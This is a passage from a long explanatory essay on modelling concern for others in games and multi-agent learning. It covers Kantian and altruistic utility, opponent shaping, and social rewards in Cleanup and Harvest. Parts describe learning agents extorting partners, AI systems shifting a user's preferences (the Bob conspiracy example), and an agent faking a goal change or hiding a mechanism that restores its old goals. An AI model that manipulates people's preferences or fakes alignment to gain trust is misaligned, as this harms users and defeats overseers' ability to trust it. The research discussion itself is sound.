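For a Kantian, cooperating is a best response to a defector once κ reaches 1/3, and to a cooperator once κ reaches 1/2. For an altruist who maximises own payoff + w · other's payoff, the thresholds for w were 1/4 and 2/3. The thresholds differ because an altruist deciding whether to defect on a cooperator considers the 3 points Column would lose, while a Kantian considers the 1 point it would get if both defected. As with altruists, Kantians between the two thresholds play Chicken, and a selfish partner can exploit those above the higher one.

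The difference is much greater in Hi-Lo. If Column plays Lo, Row gets 2κ from Hi and 1 from Lo, so it plays Hi when κ is above 1/2. If Column plays Hi, Row gets 2 from Hi and only κ from Lo, so it plays Hi again. The only equilibrium between two such players is therefore for both to play Hi. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, prove this for any number of players and show that no amount of altruism has the same effect.

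A Kantian Row can do harm, though. If Column is selfish and sure to play Lo, a Row with κ above 1/2 still plays Hi, and both get nothing. An altruistic Row would play Lo to match Column.

In a large group, the same stubbornness can be useful. Suppose each player interacts with all the others, and everyone starts by playing Lo. With these payoffs, a selfish player switches to Hi once a third of the others have, a player with κ = 0.25 switches once two ninths have, and a player with κ above 1/2 switches without waiting for anyone. The most moral players switch first, then the less moral, and the selfish may switch last. In Alger and Weibull's example, where the good match is worth four times as much as the bad one, a moral fifth of the group can switch first and eventually lead the selfish four fifths to switch too.

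Morality can also undermine cooperation that rests on threats. GRIM, the strategy that answers one defection by defecting forever, works only if the players would carry out the punishment. With κ between 1/3 and 1/2, Row would rather cooperate with a defector than punish it, yet still gains by defecting on a cooperator, so GRIM fails however long the game is likely to last. For altruists, GRIM fails over a wider range, with w between 1/4 and 2/3. The range for moral players follows from Alger and Weibull's own formulas, which contradicts their statement that moral players escape the problem when T − R is greater than P − S, as it is here.

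All these thresholds assume that a player either cooperates or defects. If players can instead choose a probability of cooperating, and the Kantian test applies to that probability, two Kantians in the Prisoner's Dilemma have an equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ). Cooperation starts at κ = 1/4 and becomes certain only at 2/3. Two altruists with w = κ have an equilibrium with the same probability. Alger and Weibull found that Kantians and altruists of equal weight also give equal amounts in a game where players choose how much to give to a shared pot. A designer who lets agents choose from a continuous range may therefore see no difference between the two motives.

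### Supporting the other player

In 1957, the French mathematician Claude Berge sketched the idea of a *Berge equilibrium*, in which each player makes the choice that gives the other the highest payoff, given what the other is doing. In a Nash equilibrium, each player maximizes its own payoff instead.

Colman and colleagues prove that the Berge equilibria of a two-player game are the Nash equilibria of the same game with the players' payoffs swapped. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always gives the other player more, so mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium. This is the same calculation as for a concern weight of λ = 1.

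In Hi-Lo, the two players always receive equal payoffs, so swapping their payoffs changes nothing and both matches are Berge equilibria. A Row player who wants only to help Column still has to guess which choice would help. Some games have no Berge equilibrium in pure strategies. Colman and colleagues give the example of two housemates choosing bedroom colours, where one wants the colours to match and the other wants them to differ.

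### Are these models really new?

Alger and Weibull argue that agents with Kantian utility are not irrational, because they maximise a utility function defined on pairs of strategies. But this utility isn't a function of the players' payoffs. In Hi-Lo, both players get nothing from either mismatch, yet Row values the mismatch at 2κ if it played Hi and at κ if it played Lo.

Including who did what in the description of outcomes would solve that problem, but it would not account for randomising. At κ = 1/2, with Column sure to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row gets a utility of 3 from either cooperating or defecting, but 3.125 from tossing a fair coin to choose between them. An agent that maximises expected utility over outcomes never strictly prefers a coin toss between two equally good options. So Kantian utility can predict a strict preference for randomising that an ordinary utility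 function over outcomes cannot, provided the test applies to the coin toss itself.

Team reasoning is harder to pin down this way, because a utility function can imitate it. Let Row's utility be its own payoff plus d times the highest total payoff still possible given its action. In Hi-Lo, the highest total is 4 after Hi and 2 after Lo, so Hi is dominant once d is above 1/2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest total is 6 after cooperating and 5 after defecting, so cooperating is dominant once d is above 2. If both players have this utility function with d above these thresholds, they make the choices a team would make, though neither asks what "we" should do.

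Defenders of team reasoning have a good reply, which is that this kind of imitation is too easy. If a theory predicts a particular combination of choices in a game, we can give every player a utility of 1 when that combination occurs and 0 otherwise, and no player can then do better than play its part. Because this works for any such theory, matching the predictions of team reasoning isn't enough to show that it is a theory about payoffs.

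Defenders also object, as Ross did, that adjusting the payoffs changes the game. This matters less to someone building an agent than how the agent handles a new game, particularly one in which the players should do different things. In Istrate's example, the players get 10 each if both choose C and 6 each if both choose S. If they choose differently, the one who chose S gets 200 and the other gets 100.

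A fully Kantian player, with κ = 1, that doesn't randomise picks C, because 10 is more than 6. If it can randomise, it chooses each action about half the time and expects about 79. The imitation of team reasoning favours neither action, since a total of 300 is possible after each. Two players who ask what "we" should do also face a tie at first, but they can include a shared coin toss among their plans and let it decide who plays S. Each then expects 150. This is an advantage of having the pair choose instead of each player, although it requires a coin that both players can see.

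Ties can lower payoffs even when the players should do the same thing. In another of Istrate's games, two different matches tie, each giving both players 5 points. If one player aims for the first match and the other for the second, they get 1 and 2, the lowest payoffs in the game. Istrate also proves that in large games, deciding whether any shared random strategy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

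### What people do

The near-unanimous choice of Hi counts against every theory that explains cooperation by concern for payoffs alone. But it doesn't prove that people reason as a team, because a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose Hi or Lo expects 1 point from Hi and only half a point from Lo. Cognitive hierarchy theory builds on this idea by supposing that people respond to partners who think less deeply than they do.

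A better test needs a game where the two explanations predict different choices. Colman and colleagues discuss one in which both players get 9 if they cooperate and 7 if neither does, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the other player gets 8. Against a partner who chooses at random, cooperating earns 4.5 on average and not cooperating earns 7.5, but team reasoning still leads to cooperation. Colman and colleagues cite experiments from 2008 as evidence that people reason as a team quite often.

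About half of all choices in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas are cooperative, which team reasoning, altruism and Kantian utility can all explain. An experiment by Daniel Batson and Nadia Ahmad, which Colman and colleagues describe, better distinguishes these explanations. Participants made their choice after learning that their partner had already defected. The experimenters had led some of them to feel empathy for the partner, who had been through a painful break-up, and 45 per cent of this group cooperated, compared with none of the control group.

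Concern for the partner's payoff can explain the 45 per cent, but doing one's part in mutual cooperation can't, because mutual cooperation was no longer possible. A team that ranks outcomes by total payoff might also cooperate here, but then some of the control group should have cooperated too, unless empathy triggers the "we" frame.

The prediction of Kantian utility for the control group depends on what the agent imagines everyone doing. If it tests the single act of cooperating, then with the payoffs used here it cooperates with a known defector when κ is at least 1/3. If it tests a whole rule, such as "cooperate first, then copy the other", it can defect against a defector without a moral penalty, because nobody would defect first if everyone followed the rule. Testing rules instead of acts therefore also protects a Kantian agent from exploitation when it moves second.

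Experiments on giving can't separate these motives. Alger and Weibull apply their utility function to Charness and Rabin's choice between keeping 25 and giving another person 350. They assume that the benefit of money grows with its logarithm and that people consider what rule they would want before knowing who will give. With κ = 0.15, the best gift is about 27, close to the 25 people gave. But an altruist who puts a weight of 0.15 on the other person's benefit would give the same amount.

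## Letting agents change one another

An agent in Levine's model treats spiteful partners worse than kind ones, but its own altruism coefficient never changes. People, however, often come away from an encounter fonder or warier than they were. Some models allow for this by letting one agent's conduct change how much another cares, what it learns, or what it is trying to achieve. Agents that would not have cooperated at the start may then cooperate later, but each also gains a reason to try to influence the other.

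### Concern that grows and shrinks

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player's λ rises by 0.1 when its partner cooperates and falls by 0.1 when its partner defects, but stays between 0 and 1. In the first round, each player makes the best response to expected cooperation, and after that to its partner's last move. As before, a player needs a λ of at least 0.4 to cooperate with a cooperator and at least 0.2 to cooperate with a defector.

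If Row starts at 0.45 and Column at 0.35, the game goes like this:

| Round | Row's λ | Column's λ | Row's move | Column's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Cooperate | Defect |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Column's defection lowers Row's λ to 0.35, which is still high enough for Row to cooperate with a defector. Row's cooperation raises Column's λ to 0.45, which is high enough for Column to cooperate with a cooperator. From round two, both cooperate and their concern keeps growing. If both λ values had stayed fixed, Column would have defected against a cooperating Row in every round.

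Other starting points lead elsewhere:

| Starting weights | What happens | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.35 | Both cooperate from round two | 3 each |
| 0.45 and 0.15 | The players take turns exploiting each other, three rounds at a time | 2.5 each |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | Mutual defection and mutual cooperation alternate | 2 each |
| 0.15 and 0.15 | Both defect in every round | 1 each |

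If two players both start with λ = 0.35, both defect, which lowers each λ to 0.25. Each player's best response to a defector is then to cooperate, so both cooperate and each λ returns to 0.35. Fixed weights of 0.35 would produce the same cycle of defection and cooperation. If the players instead start at 0.45 and 0.15, each round of exploitation lowers the victim's λ by 0.1 and raises the exploiter's by 0.1, until the roles reverse.

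None of these players tries to change its partner. Suppose instead that Column has a fixed λ of zero and knows how Row's λ changes. If Row starts at 0.45, Column can alternate between defecting and cooperating, starting with a defection. Row's λ then moves between 0.35 and 0.45, and Row cooperates every time, so Column averages 4 points a round and Row 1.5. Column can exploit Row even more after a long run of cooperation has raised Row's λ. At 0.95, Column can defect eight times in a row before Row stops cooperating.

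### Wanting to influence and to be influenced

The players in that example respond to each other, but they do not want contact. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) suggest that people want contact from infancy, and that this includes wanting others to understand them. They looked for an intrinsic reward that would make artificial agents seek each other out even without an external reward for doing so.

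They used a simulated version of the *perceptual crossing* experiment. In the original, two people each move an avatar along a loop with a mouse and feel a buzz when it touches the other person's avatar, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that copies the other avatar's movements at a set distance. When one person touches the shadow, the other feels nothing. Only contact between the two avatars is mutual, and human pairs spend most of their time on it.

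Fernando and colleagues first gave their agents a reward for curiosity. Each agent had a small neural network that predicted whether the agent would touch something at the next step. The reward was highest when a confident prediction turned out to be wrong. Over five runs, the agents showed no overall preference for each other, because they could also find surprises by playing with the object or the shadow.

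Rewards for reciprocal interaction did produce a preference. One of them used *mutual information*, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

The mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit if X is a coin toss and Y always copies it, and 0 if Y ignores X. Each agent's reward had two parts. *Influence* was the mutual information between the contacts the agent made by moving and those it felt soon afterwards while keeping still. *Impressionability* was the mutual information between the contacts it felt while still and those it then made by moving. The agent earned more when its recent behaviour raised these quantities. In five runs with this reward, contact with the other agent was far more common than any other kind.

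The amount of contact stayed about the same when impressionability was removed, so that both agents wanted only to influence. The agents took turns influencing each other, and an agent close enough to influence its partner was also close enough for its partner to influence it.

Impressionability, the reward for being influenced by a partner, mattered in another task. One agent saw a signal showing which half of the loop its partner should be in, and earned a point for every step the partner spent there. The partner could not see the signal and earned nothing for being in either half. Without the mutual-information reward, the partner didn't cooperate. With the reward, interaction was itself rewarding, and the first agent learned to use it to guide the partner. Performance fell when the experimenters removed impressionability, because an agent rewarded only for influencing its partner gives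 the partner less opportunity to lead it.

These experiments are small, with hand-built measures of influence and pairs of agents that learned habits specific to each other. They show how one agent's attention can become another's reward, but attention is different from concern. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Column player that always does the opposite of Row's last move reveals as much about that move as one that copies it. When both players always cooperate, there is no mutual information between their moves, because the moves never vary. A designer who wants agents to seek each other out and also treat each other well would have to reward both behaviors.

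### Learning that anticipates another's learning

Agents can also change one another without any special social reward. Most simple learners treat the other agent as a fixed part of the environment, but an agent that uses *opponent shaping* accounts for how its own behaviour will change what the other learns.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. Write V₁ and V₂ for the two players' expected total payoffs, and θ₁ and θ₂ for the adjustable numbers that determine their policies. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA has Row imagine that Column takes a learning step of size α, and then raise:

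V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + α · ∂V₂/∂θ₂)

The last term is the direction in which Column would change its policy to raise its own payoff. This direction depends on θ₁, so Row can choose a policy that leads Column to learn something that benefits Row. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the researchers' surprise when LOLA agents, unlike ordinary learners, rediscovered tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

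But the same reasoning can lead to exploitation. Suppose Column learns only one number, its probability q of cooperating in each round, and adjusts it to raise its average payoff. Row always defects after Column defects, and cooperates with probability x after Column cooperates. Column's average payoff is then:

1 − q + 4xq − xq²

If x is 1, Row is playing tit-for-tat. Column's payoff rises steadily from 1 at q = 0 to 3 at q = 1, so Column learns to cooperate every time and both players get 3. If x is one half, Column's payoff still rises until q = 1, but only from 1 to 1.5. Column learns to cooperate every time, while Row defects half the time and averages 4. These are the same averages that a selfish Column got by manipulating Row's λ. If Row reciprocates less than half the time, Column no longer learns to cooperate every time and Row earns less, so x = ½ is Row's best choice. This is a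 form of *extortion*, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012.

If both players reciprocate only half the time, cooperation dies out and each gets 1. If Row then cooperates one extra time, it loses 1 point, but there is a one-half chance that Column will cooperate in return in the next round, which would gain Row 4 points. Row therefore gains by being more generous, and so does Column.

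In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that learning-aware agents, which can observe how others learn, came to extort naive learners. Two agents that had already learned to extort became cooperative when trained against each other. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, but groups of only learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. In the mixed groups, the naive learners gave learning-aware agents a reason to switch from defection to extortion, and the presence of other extorters then gave them a reason to cooperate.

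This also explains why LOLA agents cooperate. Each agent simulates a partner that starts as a copy of its real partner, which is itself a shaper, and then learns naively. If the agents simulate only a few learning steps, the simulated partner still resembles a shaper, and they cooperate. After many steps, it becomes an ordinary naive learner. Meulemans and colleagues found that both LOLA agents then tried to extort each other and earned little.

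More recent work doesn't use a separate group of naive learners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, the class of neural networks that includes language models. These models can use the history of play to adapt to a partner during a game, without changing their weights. Each learner played half its 100-round games against another learner and half against simple strategies drawn at random, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. The learners converged to cooperation. When they were told who the opponent was, or when the simple strategies were left out, they ended up defecting against each other.

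An agent that has to work out who its opponent is becomes adaptable, which lets another agent extort it. Weis and colleagues confirmed this by freezing an adaptable agent's weights and training a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Cooperation therefore depended on both agents being able to resist.

Language models can shape each other too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One copy updated its weights after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after its partner had updated five times. The shaper ended up with 3.96 points a round and its partner with 0.10. Mutual defection would have given each of them 1. A Column that climbs its own average payoff would never end up with so little, since it could return to defecting. This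 suggests that the shaper was exploiting weaknesses in how its partner learned, as well as offering it a poor bargain.

Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, without changing its partner's, and all runs reached mutual cooperation. They also considered paying the shaper the sum of both players' points, but in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperates and its partner exploits it by defecting. A λ of one half has the same weakness. So the shaper's goal largely determined whether shaping helped its partner.

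### A concern weight inside the learning rule

LOLA needs access to the other agent's policy and requires expensive second derivatives. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler rule that has a similar effect. It uses *advantages*, which measure how much better a particular choice is than the agent's average in that situation. An ordinary learner makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Duque and colleagues replace Row's advantage A₁ with:

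A₁ + βγ · H · A₂

Here A₂ is Column's advantage, and H adds up Row's own past advantages, with less weight on older ones. The discount factor γ gives later payoffs less weight, and β measures how sharply Column's choices follow its expected payoffs. Row does more of what is good for Column when the interaction has gone well for Row (H is positive) and less of it when the interaction has gone badly (H is negative).

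This has the familiar form own payoff + w · other's payoff, with w = βγH. If we ignore later rounds, the rule favours cooperating with a cooperator once w exceeds 2/3, the same threshold as for an altruist. Like the λ in the opening illustration, w grows after good treatment and shrinks after bad. But Duque and colleagues derived it by assuming that Row wants only its own payoff and that Column will respond to incentives. Someone who saw only the formula could easily mistake Row's instrumental cooperation for concern for Column.

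The trained agents played something close to tit-for-tat. In a game where two agents collect coins and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, they cooperated with one another and did not let a constant defector exploit them. Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. This keeps good outcomes stable, but it also means the term cannot get two agents that already always defect to cooperate. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) attributes part of the method's success to a strong initial bias towards cooperation.

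Row also needs to know Column's rewards to estimate Column's advantage. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) tries to shape the other agent's beliefs instead of its policy. This improved behaviour in some controlled games with mixed motives, but results in richer games with hidden roles depended heavily on how well the agent estimated payoffs. Larger groups are another difficulty. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that a method based on reputation and gossip clearly outperformed LOLA and another shaping method in a ten-agent game about donating to others.

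*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary multi-agent training drove language models towards greedy play in every social dilemma it tested, so some such method is needed. Fixed social rewards are an alternative, but they do not by themselves make an agent consider what its partner will learn.

### Making others easier to satisfy

Shaping becomes more troubling when an agent can change what another agent wants. An agent that values another's satisfaction can increase it by giving that agent what it wants, or by changing its wants to match what it already gets.

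Suppose Row gives half its weight to its own payoff and half to Column's utility, and Column starts out selfish. Column defects, and Row does best by cooperating, so Row gets no points, Column gets 5, and Row's utility is 2.5. Now suppose Row can raise Column's λ to 0.8. Column will then cooperate whatever Row does. If Row defects, it gets 5 points and Column gets none, but Column's utility is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so Row's utility is 4.5. The outcome Column used to rank last is now the one it ranks first. Row now exploits Column instead of treating it generously, even though it still gives Column's utility the same weight.

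If Row valued Column's payoff instead, it would get 2.5 from exploiting the devoted Column and 3 from cooperating with it, so it would cooperate. Row would still have a reason to change Column, because mutual cooperation is worth more to Row than the 2.5 it started with.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for AI systems that serve people. In its model, a person's reward function R_θ depends on a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects the person's judgements, and the system's actions can change θ. In one example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. The first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further showing at 100. Over three steps, showing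 him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 30. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it isn't a general solution. Clickbait pleases a reader now but loses the site the reader's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximise engagement already resemble the system in Bob's example.

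Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that a person and a personalised AI form a small social system in which each adapts to the other. The AI learns the user's preferences, and long contact with it may change the user's preferences, judgement and sense of self. The paper cites figures from 2023 and 2024 showing that Character AI, a platform for AI companions, received 20,000 queries a second, and that people spent four times as long in its conversations as with ChatGPT. Some users say that a companion relieves their loneliness, while others describe dependence.

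They argue that this matters even if the AI system feels nothing, because perceiving a relationship is enough to change the user. They also point out that much of the research on how people respond to computers comes from single sessions, which cannot show how preferences drift over months. The case for concern therefore rests more on the incentives and on users' own reports than on measured long-term change.

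### Changing one's own goals to win trust

An agent may also have a reason to change itself. A selfish Row that moves first will cooperate with a Column that dislikes being ahead, as in the earlier example, but will defect against a Column that is selfish or has a λ of one half. If a selfish Column could visibly acquire a strong enough dislike of being ahead, it would get 3 points instead of 1, which is better even by its old, selfish goal.

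This is an exception to the common argument in AI safety that a capable agent will protect its goals because changing them would make it less likely to achieve them. Steve Omohundro, who helped develop that argument, noted the exception in 2008. The change helps the agent only if it is affected by how other agents treat it and those agents can see at least part of its goals. An agent that expects to overpower everyone else has no such reason to change.

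This result makes concern harder to distinguish from instrumental cooperation, because Column acquires its dislike of being ahead for selfish reasons, but afterwards the dislike is real. Column will then return Row's cooperation even when defecting would bring it 5 points, and it has no wish to change back. Before the change, however, Column would do even better by faking it, as long as Row is unlikely to notice. Column might also change sincerely but install a hidden mechanism that later restores its old goal. Row would then have to inspect how Column's goals can change, as well as what they are now.

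The same reasoning can favour spite. An agent might come to want revenge even when taking it harms the agent itself, so that others are afraid to attack it. It might also acquire a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail, so that nobody tries it. Agents that choose their own goals will therefore come to care about others only when caring leads others to treat them better.

### Is it all one larger game?

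A sceptic could say that nothing in these models really changes what an agent wants. In the illustration with changing weights, the two values of λ and the players' last moves describe the state of the game, and fixed rules determine every later move from that state. The sceptic would therefore treat the illustration as one larger game, played by agents whose rules never change.

This is right as a claim about behaviour, because the larger game has the same moves, points and cycles. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a single AI system and a person whose preferences change. For any rule U that scores a whole history, including the changes in preferences, there is an ordinary decision problem with one fixed reward function and exactly the same best policies. They construct it by adding the full history to the state and giving the score U as the reward at the end.

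But the proof takes U as given, and choosing U was the hard part. In the example where Row raises Column's λ to 0.8, Column goes from exploiting Row to serving it. This is a fall from 5 to 0 by Column's earlier preferences and a rise from 1 to 4 by its later ones. Adding λ to the state lets a modeller record both judgements, but the modeller must still choose between them. The seemingly natural rule of scoring each moment by the preferences held at that moment is the one that rewards converting Bob.

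Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics alone can't supply the answer. They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudges and would want them even when she is tired. The model gives both cases the same states, actions and numbers, yet many people would approve of influencing Diana and object to influencing Bob. Carroll and colleagues partly accept the reply that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different. However, a modeller who added a label for legitimate influence would be supplying the missing judgement themselves.

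They compare eight rules for making that judgement:

| Rule | Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or leave the person unhappy later |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on their natural course |
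| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

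The initial rule can keep people in lives they hate, though it may look safest because it seems to give the system no reason to alter anyone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into that life and keep him there.

The last rule permits a policy only if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing under every preference the person could have. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that doing nothing means Row leaves Column selfish and keeps cooperating while Column defects, so that Column gets 5 points. The rule would then forbid Row from raising Column's λ to 0.8 and cooperating with it, because mutual cooperation is 2 points worse for Column under its original selfish preference. With λ at 0.8, Column would rate mutual cooperation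 at 3 and the existing arrangement at only 1, but under this rule the new preference cannot outweigh the selfish one.

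## Training learning agents with concern for others

Designers usually make a learning agent care about others by adding a *social term* to its reward at each step, a number that depends on how the other agents are doing. The agent then learns in the ordinary way. A short calculation shows what the term will do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in richer environments cooperating can take hundreds of small steps, none of them labelled as cooperation, so researchers have to train the agents to find out.

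### Dilemmas that unfold over time

In a *sequential social dilemma*, agents act over many steps, and cooperation is a pattern of behavior rather than a single choice. Much of the research uses two such games, in which agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they eat.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river stays fairly clean. Waste keeps building up in the river. Cleaning it earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples, so each agent does better if others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Each agent has an incentive to eat the last apples before another agent does. Agents can often also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

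A social term that compares agents has to establish who is ahead, and the rewards from a single step can't show this. Suppose two agents take turns eating one apple per step. At every step one of them is a full point ahead, exactly as if it were eating all the apples. The usual remedy is to compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

running total = d · previous running total + reward now

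With d = 0.9, the totals of two agents that take turns settle at about 5.3 and 4.7. If one agent eats every apple, the totals approach 10 and 0. The gap between the totals is now much smaller when the agents share.

In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues used totals of this kind to give learning agents the inequity aversion of Fehr and Schmidt. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports that dislike of being ahead led agents to share the cleaning in Cleanup, and dislike of being behind led them to punish greedy agents in Harvest. In 2020, Kevin McKee and colleagues studied populations whose members had different *social value orientations*, a measure from psychology that expresses concern for others as an angle. An agent at 0 degrees cares only about itself, and one at 45 degrees weights its own and others' outcomes equally. A λ of 0.4 corresponds to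 about 34 degrees.

### Combining altruism and fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put both motives into one formula. For two agents with positive rewards, and with λ as the weight on the other, it is:

u = [(1 − λ) · own^ρ + λ · other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here "own" and "other" are the rewards each agent collects from then on, rather than those it has already collected. At ρ = 1 the formula is the plain weighted average. Lower values of ρ penalise unequal outcomes more.

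For Cleanup, Wei and colleagues chose λ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, λ = 0.7 with ρ = 1 would make cooperation dominant. With ρ = 0.2, defecting on a cooperator yields only 0.01, but cooperating with a defector yields 0.84, slightly less than the 1 from mutual defection. The fairness term therefore makes cooperation the better choice only if the other player also cooperates, so cooperating depends on trust.

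They trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean failed, with ten runs for each method. Both agents became regular cleaners in nine runs with the combined reward and in two with inequity aversion. A third method rewarded each agent with the average of both agents' points, equivalent to a λ of one half. In all ten of its runs, one agent cleaned and the other ate. Plain altruism of this kind gives agents a reason to get the river cleaned but not to share the work. Pairs with the combined reward earned 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.18 for the shared average and 0.14 for inequity aversion.

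The combined reward's lead was smaller when cleaning always worked. Both agents cleaned in six of ten runs, compared with three for inequity aversion. In Harvest, agents with the combined reward earned 0.72 points per step and those with inequity aversion earned 0.43, but Wei and colleagues trained every method from a single random seed, so chance could account for some of the difference. Most of their experiments had only two agents, which makes it much easier to notice who isn't helping.

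### Doing without the other agent's reward

All of these methods give each agent the others' rewards, which an agent outside a simulation would rarely see. Mohamed and colleagues removed this input. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate others' rewards from what it sees happen to them. An agent that has learned that eating an apple is worth 1 point can estimate another agent's reward by counting the apples that agent eats. During training, each agent still needs access to the others' observations and actions.

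They used the estimates in two ways. One adds a social term to the reward, as before. The other changes how strongly the agent learns from each action, without changing the reward, so that an action becomes more likely if the others did well afterward. Some agents also had a *look-ahead*, which estimates how much another agent is about to earn.

The table shows results from Cleanup with five agents, averaged over eight runs with random seeds not used for tuning. "Benevolence" means valuing the average outcome of the other agents.

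| Social term | How agents judge others' outcomes | Apples per episode | Apples for the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolence | True rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Own estimates, used in the learning step | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion | Own estimates plus look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

Agents can evidently learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. However, the table doesn't show that estimated rewards work better than true ones, because the methods differ in other ways too. When Mohamed and colleagues put the benevolent agents' estimates into the reward, the group collected 1,512 apples and the poorest agent again got nothing. Among the inequity-averse agents, only those in the last row had the look-ahead. The look-ahead probably helped because running totals are misleading for agents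 that clean. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even though apples are about to grow for it, and agents that strongly dislike being ahead then stop eating.

In Harvest, seven agents without a social term collected a total of 211 points. Benevolent agents collected 416 with their own estimates and 657 with true rewards, but about 560 of those 657 points went to a single agent. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards ended at −1,935 points, a total they could reach only by firing at one another.

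The look-ahead failed when each agent could see only the area around itself. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that used it collected nothing, although they still estimated other agents' rewards almost perfectly. Estimating what another agent will earn from an unfamiliar part of the map was much harder than recognising that it has eaten an apple. Benevolent agents that used their estimates in the learning step still collected about 1,280.

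Judging others by one's own rewards also assumes that everyone values the same things. In a further test, two of the five agents earned 2 points per apple instead of 1. The agents still cooperated, but even those that could see the true rewards ignored the difference when dividing the apples. The test therefore can't show how much a wrong estimate would harm agents that would otherwise have acted on the difference.

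In a third game, Escape Room, three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that the other two can leave and gain 10 each. Agents without a social term never learned to do this. Several kinds of social agent reached the best possible total of 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever every time. To make this fairer, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running record of who had gained in past episodes and reduced the value of further gains to agents that were ahead. The inequity-averse agents then shared the lever-pulling in all eight runs, but the average total fell to 13.1. They had no way to agree on whose turn it was, so too many or too few often pulled at once.

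### The concern weight in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

These games show that social terms can work, but they are too complex to reveal exactly why. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its agents use *active inference*, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent picks actions that it expects to bring outcomes it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. The agent scores each action by its *expected free energy*, where lower is better. In this study, that score is the negative of the expected payoff, minus a bonus for learning about the partner.

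Each agent gives weight λ, the concern weight, to its partner's score and 1 − λ to its own. It also predicts what its partner will do, either with a fixed model of the partner or by inferring the partner's habits and concern weight from past moves. The main experiments ran for 100 rounds with 20 random seeds, and the agents looked only one move ahead.

Mutual cooperation passed 50 per cent near λ = 0.40. This is no surprise, since the elementary calculation already gives a threshold of 0.4. Albarracin and colleagues' own formula contains the same result. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is:

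5λ − 1 − p

This is zero at λ = 0.2 if the partner is sure to defect and at λ = 0.4 if the partner is sure to cooperate.

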